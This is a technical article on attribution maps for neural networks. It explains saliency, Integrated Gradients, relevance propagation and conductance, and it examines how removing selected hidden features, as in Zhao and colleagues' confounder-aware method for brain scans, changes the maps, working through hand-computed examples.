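# Removing selected hidden features from input attributions

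## Gradients, hidden features and input attributions

An input attribution gives a score to each part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel of a photograph, a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) of a brain scan, or a token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. The score should reflect how much that part matters to the network's output, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the input. Some attribution methods also remove from the map the influence of selected values that the network computes between input and output. A neuroscientist might do this to see what a classifier has learned about a disease without the traces of ordinary ageing.

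A network computes in layers, which can be divided into an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns the input into numbers called hidden features, and the predictor turns those numbers into a score, such as the probability that a scan comes from a patient. *Confounder-Aware Visualization of ConvNets* (Zhao, Adeli and colleagues, 2019) divides its brain-scan classifiers this way. The encoder consists of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and the predictor is a small network that takes only the encoder's output as input. A hidden feature is the value of one unit for a given input, or of one channel of units (the outputs of a single filter at every position), and it doesn't have to correspond to anything a person could name.

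### The gradient and the chain rule

The gradient of the score s with respect to the input is a list of partial derivatives, one per pixel. The entry ∂s/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel xᵢ changes slightly and the other pixels stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displays the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel as an image, called a saliency map. For colour images, it uses the largest absolute value across the colour channels. The reasoning starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Back-propagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient in one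 pass from the output back to the input.

Back-propagation is an application of the chain rule. For a layer of hidden features hⱼ, the rule reads

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂s/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Each term of the sum is the score's sensitivity to one hidden feature multiplied by that feature's sensitivity to the pixel. The formula assumes that the input affects the score only through this layer. A connection that skips the layer adds another term.

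For example, a network might have two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden features, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The predictor computes the score s = 3h₁ − h₂. For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, this gives h₁ = 5, h₂ = 3 and s = 12. Both ReLUs receive positive inputs, so the derivatives are the coefficients in these formulas.

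| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Term through h₁ | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Term through h₂ | (−1) × 2 = −2 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 |
| Gradient (sum) | 1 | 10 |

The saliency map is (1, 10). Without the row for h₂, it would be (3, 9). Pixel 1's score triples because the two paths from pixel 1 to the score make contributions of opposite sign, which partly cancel in the full map. Leaving a feature out of a map can therefore raise a pixel's score as well as lower it. The map doesn't show this cancellation because the absolute value is taken after the sum.

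A single operation, the stop-gradient, can drop the row. It passes a feature's value forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient sent back through that feature by zero, which is called masking the gradient. Applying it to h₂ leaves the score at 12 and gives the gradient (3, 9). The alternative is fixing the feature, which replaces h₂ in the forward computation with a constant that no longer depends on the input. In this small network, both methods give the same map.

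The edited map depends on how the network is built inside, while the full gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, but their maps can differ once a hidden feature's term is removed. Near the input above, the example network computes s = x₁ + 10x₂. A second network could compute the same thing with hidden features h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Its full gradient is also (1, 10), but without its second feature the map is (1, 0). A map with features removed is therefore specific to the network and to the layer where the features were removed.

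### Scores that add up

A saliency map shows sensitivity, and its entries have no meaningful total. Several other methods try to divide the score itself among the pixels. The simplest is gradient times input:

Aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe gradient × input in *Not Just A Black Box* as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In the example, the products are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 10 = 10. They add up to the score of 12 because the network has no constant terms (biases) and stays in one linear piece between zero and the input.

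It can also fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-pixel function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the pixel no credit at all, although the pixel is the only thing that moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

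IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) dα

For the flat function with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 1, the whole change in output. The scores always sum to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

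Users of the method must choose a baseline to represent the absence of a signal, usually a black image for photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Later work produced counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) showed in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that uniqueness holds under different sets of axioms.

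Layer-wise relevance propagation does without an explicit gradient. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the score at the output, call it relevance, and hand it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Under the basic rule each unit k shares its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it:

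Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

Here aᵢ is the value of the lower unit, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k, and zₖ is the sum of all such weighted inputs to k. The shares of each unit add to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer and the pixels' relevances sum to the score. In the example, the relevances of the two features are their contributions to the score of 12, which are 15 and −3. Pixel 1 contributes 2 and pixel 2 contributes 3 to h₁ = 5, and they contribute 4 and −1 to h₂ = 3. Pixel 1 therefore gets 15 × 2/5 − 3 × 4/3 = 6 − 4 = 2, and pixel 2 gets 15 × 3/5 − 3 × (−1/3) = 9 + 1 = 10.

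Conservation alone constrains attributions very little. Bach and colleagues show that a rule can satisfy it while giving every input the same sign as the prediction, which would make every pixel evidence for the same answer. The basic rule is also undefined when zₖ is zero, so practical versions add a small number ε to the denominator (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Explainability*). This ε absorbs some of the relevance, as do biases unless the rule accounts for them.

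All of these sum-preserving methods gave (2, 10) in the example, and so does Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, because the gradient is constant along the path. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the basic relevance rule reduces to gradient times input when the activations are piecewise linear and the biases are included in the denominators. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) extends the point, for smooth functions, to any method that meets the usual axioms and a continuity condition. The scores of such a method equal a gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose bound grows with the curvature of the model. On a linear model the remainder is zero, so the methods agree.

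Real networks are nonlinear, and attribution methods give different results on them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, every attribution method makes assumptions, and an attribution map means little unless those assumptions are stated.

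### Why leave a feature out

The best-developed reason for removing selected hidden features from an attribution is confounding. A confounder is a variable related to both the image and the label, so a model may use it in place of the condition of interest. If the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a classifier can do well by detecting age, and its saliency map will highlight brain regions that change with age. Zhao and colleagues wanted the part of the map related to the diagnosis, and they reasoned that some hidden features carry more of the age signal than others.

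A watermark is a simpler example of the same problem. If most training photographs of one class carry a photographer's watermark in the corner, the network may learn to use it to identify the class. The watermark will then dominate an attribution map of the network's decision. Someone who wants to see what else the network has learned about the class needs a map with the watermark's contribution removed.

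The third motive is that parts of a network's computation can be hard to interpret even when they work as intended. For every token, a language model computes weights that determine how much information that token draws from each of the others, and it repeatedly rescales its internal values. The gradient through these steps mixes changes in the content moving through the network with changes in where that content goes and how strongly. A researcher may prefer to treat the weights and scales as fixed and attribute only the content that passes through them.

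In each case the edit changes the map and leaves the model alone. The classifier of brain scans still uses age.

### Plausible maps and faithful ones

A map, edited or not, is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

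Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree.

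In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) give direct evidence that visual inspection is a poor test of image attributions. They compared attributions for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and the two looked strikingly alike. They then replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced much the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell in between. Their signed scores soon lost all correlation with the originals, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because both methods multiply by the image.

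Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of tasks confounds these experiments and that some of the conclusions may be artifacts of that choice. If they are right, the conclusions about particular methods are less certain. Their objection does not make visual appeal a better test, and passing the randomization check shows only that a method's maps depend on the model in some way.

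The usual way to test an attribution further is to change something and see whether the attribution predicted the result. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered states. The second condition is needed because a blacked-out patch can lower the model's output score merely by being unlike anything in the training data. The verdict can also depend on the test. Two common tests are deleting the highest-scoring parts of the input and keeping only those parts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

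Interventions can also target hidden features, which is the more relevant check for a method said to remove some of them. Ablation changes or deletes a unit in the forward pass and measures how the output changes. In the two-pixel network, setting h₂ to zero changes the score from 12 to 15. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the unit's average over a dataset, because zero is an arbitrary value. Masking the gradient does not change the output, so it cannot serve as its own test.

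Activation patching replaces a unit's value with the value it takes on another input. On the input (1, 1), the feature h₂ equals 1, and patching that value into the original run gives a score of 14. Patching gives more control than ablation over what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Deleting a unit may disrupt the model's handling of English, of landmarks or of the sentence's form, and these effects look the same in the output. Patching in the unit's value from "The Louvre is in" changes only what differs between the two prompts, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" is evidence that the unit represents the landmark or something computed from it.

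A null result is harder to interpret, because patching a unit that is part of the mechanism can leave the output unchanged. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, this happens when a later unit responds only if two earlier units both carry the new value, so patching either one alone does nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, can therefore be wrong when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

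## Blocking the gradient and fixing the feature: when they give the same map

Zhao and colleagues describe their method of removing features from a brain-scan map in two ways, as a change to the backward pass and as a change to the network. They treat the two as equivalent, which is correct for a saliency map if the changed network uses the right constants. For Integrated Gradients, the two can give different maps. The small networks below are hand-worked examples and don't come from the cited papers.

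### From a mask to an added layer

Masking starts from the chain-rule sum. Each hidden feature hⱼ gets a number bⱼ, which is 0 for a feature to remove and 1 for a feature to keep. Zhao and colleagues set these numbers with a statistical test for confounding. The masked gradient for pixel i is

Σⱼ bⱼ · (∂s/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Back-propagation runs as usual from the score down to the hidden layer. The program multiplies the gradient there by b and then continues down to the pixels. Zhao and colleagues call this partial back-propagation.

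Each term in the sum is a product, so it disappears if either factor is zero. The mask sets the score's sensitivity to the feature to zero. Setting the feature's sensitivity to the pixel to zero would have the same effect, and a feature that is constant has no sensitivity to any pixel. Zhao and colleagues therefore insert a layer between the encoder and the predictor that computes

L(h) = b · h + (1 − b) · y

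feature by feature. A kept feature passes through, and a removed feature gives way to its entry in y, a list of the values that the trained network has already computed for that image. Ordinary back-propagation through this refactored network then produces the edited map.

The chain rule shows when this works. If g is the predictor, the original score is g(h) and the refactored score is g(L(h)). The derivative of the layer's output with respect to hⱼ is bⱼ, so the gradient of the refactored score is

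Σⱼ bⱼ · (∂g/∂hⱼ at the point L(h)) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

This matches the masked gradient except that it uses the predictor's slopes at L(h) instead of at h. For the image that supplied y, L(h) = b · h + (1 − b) · h = h, so the two maps are equal, however nonlinear the predictor is. For any other image the slopes may differ, so Zhao and colleagues refactor the network separately for each scan.

A stop-gradient, written sg, makes the stored list unnecessary:

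L(h) = b · h + (1 − b) · sg(h)

The stop-gradient layer is the mask written as a layer. It differs from the layer with y only when the input changes. It then returns the new feature values, while the layer with y keeps returning the old ones.

Researchers also use stop-gradients to hold other quantities constant during differentiation. *STAR* (2026) computes a saliency map for a robot-control model that turns camera images into movements. The model outputs a series of action vectors, but the gradient must be taken of a single number, so the paper averages the actions and projects the average onto its own direction, with a stop-gradient on the direction. If the direction is a unit vector, the stop-gradient doesn't change the map. Turning the unit vector slightly away from the average leaves the projection unchanged to first order, so the term that the stop-gradient blocks is already zero.

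### The choice of constant

The list y must hold the image's own values, as a network that multiplies two features shows. Let h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and s = h₁ · h₂, with input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3.

| Treatment of h₂ | Score | Gradient for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3 | (3, 1) |
| Masked | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Fixed at 3, its own value | 3 | (3, 0) |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

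Fixing the feature preserves the score and reproduces the masked map only when the constant is the feature's own value. Fixing h₂ at zero wipes out the score of pixel 1, although h₂ does not depend on pixel 1. The earlier two-pixel network did not show this problem because its predictor was linear, so its slopes were the same everywhere and any constant would have worked. The predictors of Zhao and colleagues pass their features through tanh, an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and flat far from it, so a different constant can change the slope for every feature that feeds the same unit.

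However, using the image's own value lets the removed feature still affect the map. The gradient for x₁ is 3 because h₂ is 3. For another image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 6, it would be 6. If h₂ tracked age, the supposedly age-free map would be twice as strong at pixel 1 for the second person, even though pixel 1 is the same in both images. Averaging over many people doesn't solve this. If h₂ averages 3 in the healthy group and 6 among the patients, the patients' average map will be twice as strong at pixel 1, entirely because of the removed feature.

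Fixing h₂ at one value for everyone, such as its dataset average, would stop it from scaling different people's maps by different amounts. But it would also change most people's scores and could create combinations of features that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore have to choose between a map at the model's actual prediction, where the removed feature still affects the strength of the others, and a map at an altered prediction, where its effect is the same for everyone.

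### How removal can raise a score

Leaving out a feature can also make a pixel that has no effect on the score appear in the map. Suppose h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ and s = 2h₁ − h₂. Substituting the features into the score gives s = 3x₁, so the second pixel cancels out and the gradient is (3, 0) at every input.

The terms through h₁ are (2, 2) and the terms through h₂ are (1, −2). Masking h₂ leaves (2, 2), so the two pixels now look equally important. But changing pixel 2 never changes the original model's score, so this result would mislead anyone who read it as a map of that model.

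More generally, let k be the part of a pixel's gradient that remains and r the part that the mask removes. The saliency changes from |k + r| to |k|, so it rises when r has the opposite sign to k and |r| is less than 2|k|. A brain region may therefore brighten when the age-related features are removed because those features were offsetting the others. Such cancellation also occurs in trained language models.

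A simple check is to mask the kept features instead and draw the removed part with its signs. In this example that gives (1, −2), so the removed feature was counteracting the kept one at pixel 2. Subtracting one saliency map from another is less reliable because saliency maps discard the signs.

### Integrated Gradients

The proof that masking and fixing agree applies only at the image itself. Integrated Gradients also uses the gradients at points between the baseline and the image, so the two operations can give different results.

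In the product network with a baseline of zero, the input at a fraction α of the way along the path is (α, 3α), and the gradient there is (3α, α). The gradient averages (1.5, 0.5) over the path. Multiplying this average by the pixel changes, 1 and 3, gives the first row of the table.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| With h₂ masked | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
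| With h₂ fixed at 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Under masking, h₂ still grows from 0 to 3 in the forward pass, so pixel 1 is multiplied by 1.5 on average. Fixing holds h₂ at 3 for the whole path, so pixel 1 is multiplied by 3. A programmer who swapped the layer that uses y for the stop-gradient layer because they give the same saliency map would halve pixel 1's score.

Masking h₂ also makes the total of the scores depend on the path. In the original method, as Sarpong and Commey explain, completeness holds along any smooth path from the baseline to the image, even though the individual scores may differ. With h₂ masked, pixel 1 gets a score of 3 if pixel 2 rises to 3 before pixel 1 moves, but 0 if pixel 1 moves first. The total varies because the masked gradient, (x₂, 0), is not the gradient of any function. Fixing h₂ avoids the problem, since (3, 0) is the gradient of the refactored score 3x₁.

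Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the image, so blocking the gradient and fixing the feature give the same map, which is (3, 0) here. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, so the two operations can give different maps. A researcher who reports an edited map from a method that uses gradients at several points should say whether the removed features could vary across those points.

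### Conductance

The masked version of Integrated Gradients corresponds to a quantity that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call conductance. They apply the chain rule inside the integral and define the conductance of a hidden unit as the part of the attribution that flows through it. For pixel i and hidden feature j,

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

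with both derivatives evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′). For the network with the cancelling pixel, the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline give:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Through h₂ | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each column sums to a pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution, and each row sums to a feature's total conductance. The whole table sums to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. Masking h₂ deletes its row, so the remaining map sums to 4, the conductance of h₁.

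With h₂ fixed, the map sums to the change in the refactored network's score, which is how much the score would fall if the kept features returned to their baseline values and the removed ones stayed where they were. In a linear network, conductance gives the same sum. In the product network, conductance gives 1.5 and fixing gives 3, because neither feature contributes anything without the other. Resetting h₁, h₂ or both lowers the score by 3, so fixing each feature in turn would give the pixels a combined credit of 6 for a score of 3. Conductance splits the 3 equally between the features. It is better suited to dividing up a score, while fixing is better suited to predicting what happens when the kept features are reset.

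*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) gives a simpler way to compute a unit's total conductance. Summing over the pixels inside the integral turns the pixel terms into dhⱼ/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the path. Total conductance is therefore ∫₀¹ (∂s/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα. A program can multiply the gradient at the unit by the change in its activation at each step and add the results, without computing the unit's derivative with respect to every pixel.

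Shrikumar and colleagues also tested how well conductance predicts the effect of resetting some of the units to baseline. Completeness guarantees a match only when all of them are reset. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 10% of units that differed most from their values on a black image and reset them to those values. In the second convolutional layer, the predicted and actual changes in output differed by 256 on average. Multiplying the gradient by each unit's difference from baseline, without the integral, did about as well, with an error of 255, though the researchers caution that this product fails where gradients have flattened out. DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input through the network, had an error of 146.

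Dhamdhere and colleagues report more favourable results. Across 100 photographs, the conductance of an image classifier's filters correlated at 0.79 with the drop in score from ablating them one at a time. Gradient times activation reached 0.92, but they point out that ablating one filter is close to measuring a gradient, which favours that method. This objection applies less to their other test, in which they used each method to select five filters and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. Its accuracy over four tasks averaged 69% with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation.

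The individual entries of the conductance table can also identify the units behind one region of a map. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) summed each unit's entries over the pixels around the right-hand light in a photograph of two traffic lights, then set the top 1% of units in a convolutional layer to zero. The attribution moved to the left-hand light, and the model's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they instead deleted the top 1% by total conductance, confidence fell to 0.939 and the attribution scattered. The example suggests that the entries contain information about location that the totals lack. However, because the units were actually deleted, the new attributions belong to the pruned network.

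### Paths around the layer and below it

A mask affects only the paths that run through its layer. In the classifiers of Zhao and colleagues, that is every path, but many other networks have skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers and add them back later. Suppose h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂ and s = h₁ + h₂ + ½x₂, where the last term comes from a skip connection. Masking h₂ lowers the gradient for pixel 2 from 1.5 to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 comes through the skip connection. To remove it, the mask has to cover the skip connection too, or be applied at a later point where the paths have joined.

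Something similar can happen with a single feature if several later layers take it as input. All of them have to receive the output of the added layer, because the gradient still flows back through any layer that receives the original value.

Units below the mask are a separate matter. A removed feature and a kept one often depend on the same lower-level unit, which might respond to the edge of a fluid-filled space in the brain. Let u = x₂ be such a unit, with h₁ = x₁ + u, h₂ = 2u and s = h₁ + h₂. The gradients are:

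| Operation | Gradient for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) |
| Mask h₂ | (1, 1) |
| Mask u | (1, 0) |

Masking h₂ leaves pixel 2 with a score of 1. This is correct for this operation because the kept feature h₁ depends on pixel 2, but it means that masking h₂ doesn't remove all information about the confounder. Masking u removes pixel 2, but also removes any legitimate information that pixel 2 contributes to h₁. If the network combines the legitimate and confounding uses of pixel 2 in one unit, no mask can separate them.

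### The controlled direct effect

Causal mediation analysis studies the same problem outside neural networks. A treatment may affect an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and partly in other ways. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, so its two effects work in opposite directions. To isolate the effect that doesn't go through the mediator, a researcher can hold the mediator at some value m and compare two levels of treatment:

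CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m)

Here x* is the reference treatment, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when the treatment is set to x and the mediator to m. This difference is the controlled direct effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the population version as an average over people.

In terms of mediation analysis, the pixel is the treatment, the removed feature is the mediator and the score is the outcome. Changing the pixel while holding the feature fixed gives a controlled direct effect, and the edited gradient is that effect per unit of a very small change. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) notes that there is a separate controlled direct effect for every value of the mediator. The gradients of 3, 1 and 0 in the product network are three such effects.

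Pearl contrasts the controlled direct effect with the natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at the value it would have under the reference treatment. He describes a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. Its controlled direct effect is not zero if the researcher sets the aspirin to an effective dose.

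For a saliency map, the reference is the image itself, so the natural feature values are the image's own and the two definitions of direct effect agree. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline instead, so the definitions can differ. In the product network, h₂ is zero at the baseline, so the natural direct effect of moving from the baseline to the image is zero, but with h₂ fixed at 3 the effect is 3. A researcher who describes an Integrated Gradients map as a direct effect therefore has to say which definition applies.

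In mediation analysis, the cancellation described earlier is called suppression. *Functional Haplotype of LIPC Induces Triglyceride-Mediated Suppression of HDL-C Levels*, a genetic study of cholesterol, uses the term when the direct effect is larger than the total effect. Pixel 2 in the cancelling-pixel example fits this definition, since its direct effect is 2 and its total effect is 0.

Holding variables constant can isolate a direct effect but not an indirect one, and in a nonlinear system, subtracting the direct effect from the total doesn't reliably give the indirect effect. In the product network, the Integrated Gradients scores minus those with h₂ fixed are (−1.5, 1.5). This would mean that pixel 1 has a negative effect through h₂, even though h₂ doesn't depend on pixel 1. Subtraction does work for plain gradients and conductance, which are sums of separate terms.

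Pearl isolates chosen paths by replacing some of the inputs to a model's equations with constants and then measuring the total effect in the modified model. A refactored network is one such modified model, and its map is an ordinary, complete attribution for a different function from the original. In the product network, raising x₂ from 3 to 4 raises the original score from 3 to 4 but leaves the refactored score at 3, so the zero for pixel 2 is correct only for the refactored network. A test of the edited map's faithfulness should therefore change the pixels and run the refactored network with the constants left in place.

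The causal terms apply only to the path from pixels to score, where anyone can make a change and compute the result, and not to the effect of a disease on the brain. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields, and labelling an edited map "confounder-free" makes this mistake easy.

A hospital also cannot remove the influence of age from its predictions by using the refactored network. The constants for each scan are the values the original network computed for it, so both networks give the same prediction. To change the predictions, the hospital would have to use the same constant for all patients, which amounts to ablation, or train the network differently. Zhao and colleagues suggest controlling for confounders during training as a possible extension of their method.

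## Synthetic images with a known confounder

Zhao and colleagues first tried their method on artificial images. They knew which parts of each image carried the confounder, so they could check whether those parts disappeared from the attribution map. The experiment also tested how they choose which features to remove, since that step can fail even when the masking works.

### Four blobs

Zhao and colleagues generated two groups of 512 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every image contains four Gaussian blobs, which are bright spots that fade smoothly from the centre, with one blob in each quarter. Blobs A and D lie on one diagonal, and B and C on the other. The researchers drew the blob widths uniformly from 2 to 6 for Group 1 and from 4 to 8 for Group 2, so a blob with a width between 4 and 6 could belong to either group.

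The classifier's encoder has three rounds of convolution, ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small window) and produces 32 hidden features. Its predictor has one hidden layer of 16 tanh units. Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on all 1,024 images, without a test set, because they wanted to interpret the network, not measure its accuracy.

The average saliency map highlighted all four blobs. Zhao and colleagues then declared the widths of B and C confounders. Nothing in the images marks these two as confounders, since B's width is related to the group in the same way as A's. The researcher has to name the confounder, as with age in the brain scans.

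The selection test flagged every feature from blocks B and C, and only features from A and D passed. Zhao and colleagues report no false negatives but several false positives, meaning the test also removed some features that represented a true group difference. After masking, the average map no longer highlighted B and C.

Some of the false positives may occur because certain features draw on more than one quarter of the image. If the filters and pooling windows are all 2 by 2, the 32 features form a 4-by-4 grid with two channels, and each feature draws on a patch about 15 pixels wide. Patches near the middle of the image cross into a neighbouring quarter, so a feature that appears to belong to A could also respond to the width of B.

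### Choosing features by regression

For each hidden feature f, Zhao and colleagues fit a linear regression across all the training images:

f = β₀ + β₁·s + β₂·z

Here s is the network's score for an image and z is the confounder. The coefficient β₂ measures how the feature changes with the confounder among images with the same score. If β₂ differs significantly from zero (t-test, p < 0.05), the feature's entry in the mask becomes 0. With several confounders, each has its own coefficient, and the feature is dropped if any of these coefficients is significant. The blob experiment used two such coefficients, for the widths of B and C.

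The regression includes the score because a feature that detects only the disease will still correlate with age if the patients are older. Comparing images with the same score is supposed to remove this indirect correlation. Zhao and colleagues describe their test as a special case of the mediation model that makes fewer assumptions and is therefore more sensitive to confounding.

They test features instead of voxels because a voxel's brightness is hard to compare between people. Brightness has meaning only relative to neighbouring voxels, and it varies from scan to scan. The same coordinates might also fall inside a fluid-filled space in one brain and in tissue in another. A hidden feature measures a geometric pattern, such as an edge, which is easier to compare across a group.

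Raising the p-value threshold catches more confounded features but also removes more legitimate ones. At 0.05, chance alone flags one clean feature in 20 when there is one confounder, and almost one in 10 when there are two. If 16 of the 32 features belong to A and D, these rates would produce one or two false positives.

The p-value also depends on the number of images, so adding images would make weaker relationships significant. With 1,024 images, the test will flag a feature if the confounder explains as little as 0.4% of the variance that the score leaves unexplained. The regression also does not measure how strongly the predictor uses the feature, so a dropped feature may have contributed almost nothing to the map.

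### Where the regression goes wrong

The regression can drop a clean feature and keep a confounded one, as the following hand-worked algebraic examples show. They don't come from Zhao and colleagues. Let d be the strength of a disease pattern and z a person's age, and suppose the two are unrelated within each group.

In one network, the hidden features are a disease feature d and an age feature z, and the score is s = d + z. Since d = s − z, the regression for d fits perfectly with β₂ = −1. The test therefore flags d, although d contains no information about age beyond the difference between the groups. This happens because two people of different ages can have the same score only if the older one has a weaker disease pattern. The test also correctly flags z, so no features remain and the map is empty.

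Adding more features weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If ten independent disease features and age all vary equally and contribute equally to the score, the correlation between each disease feature and age at a fixed score is −0.1. With 1,024 images, the test would flag each disease feature about 90% of the time. The correlation becomes stronger as the network relies more on age, so the test removes more legitimate features as confounding gets worse.

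The opposite error occurs in a network whose only feature, h = d + z, is also the score. The regression then fits perfectly with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, so the method keeps the mixed feature. The edited map is the same as the original and still includes the full influence of age.

Both errors come from using the score, which itself contains the confounder. Replacing the score in the regression with the true label corrects them in these examples:

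| Hidden feature | Correct decision | β₂ with the score | β₂ with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, where s = d + z | Keep | −1 | 0 |
| z, where s = d + z | Drop | 1 | 1 |
| d + z, where s = d + z | Drop | 0 | 1 |

This may also be why some features from A and D were not removed in the blob experiment. If the trained network gave most images a score close to 0 or 1, the score was almost the same as the label. Within each group, the widths of separately drawn blobs are unrelated, so the regression would have been unlikely to flag a clean feature.

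Using the label also has a weakness, because a feature that measures disease severity may fail the test. Older patients may have had the disease for longer, and severity would then correlate with age among the patients. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) addresses a similar problem when removing confounding during training. Its method removes the dependence between features and confounder within a class, and its medical experiment uses only the healthy group for this step, because the patients may age irregularly.

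### Information spread over several features

A straight-line regression can miss a curved relationship. Suppose the ages in a study are spread symmetrically around 50 and a feature computes (z − 50)², where z is age, so that it responds most strongly to the youngest and oldest people. The feature depends entirely on age, but its linear correlation with age is zero, so the regression does not flag it.

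Confounding can also be spread over many features. Suppose a network has 100 features hₖ = dₖ + z, where the dₖ are independent and each varies as much as z, and the score s is the sum of all the features. At a given score, the expected value of every feature is s/100 at any age, so the coefficient β₂ is zero for all 100 and they all pass. Yet their average correlates with age at 0.995, so the predictor contains almost perfect information about age.

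Using the label would expose this case, but not one in which each feature is only weakly correlated with the confounder. If 100 features with independent noise each have a correlation of 0.03 with age within the groups, a test on 1,024 images will miss about 84 of them. The sum of those 84 still correlates with age at about 0.27. In a more extreme case, one feature is a random sign r and another is r·z, where z is either 1 or −1. Neither feature alone carries any information about z, so no test of one feature at a time can detect it, but their product is exactly z.

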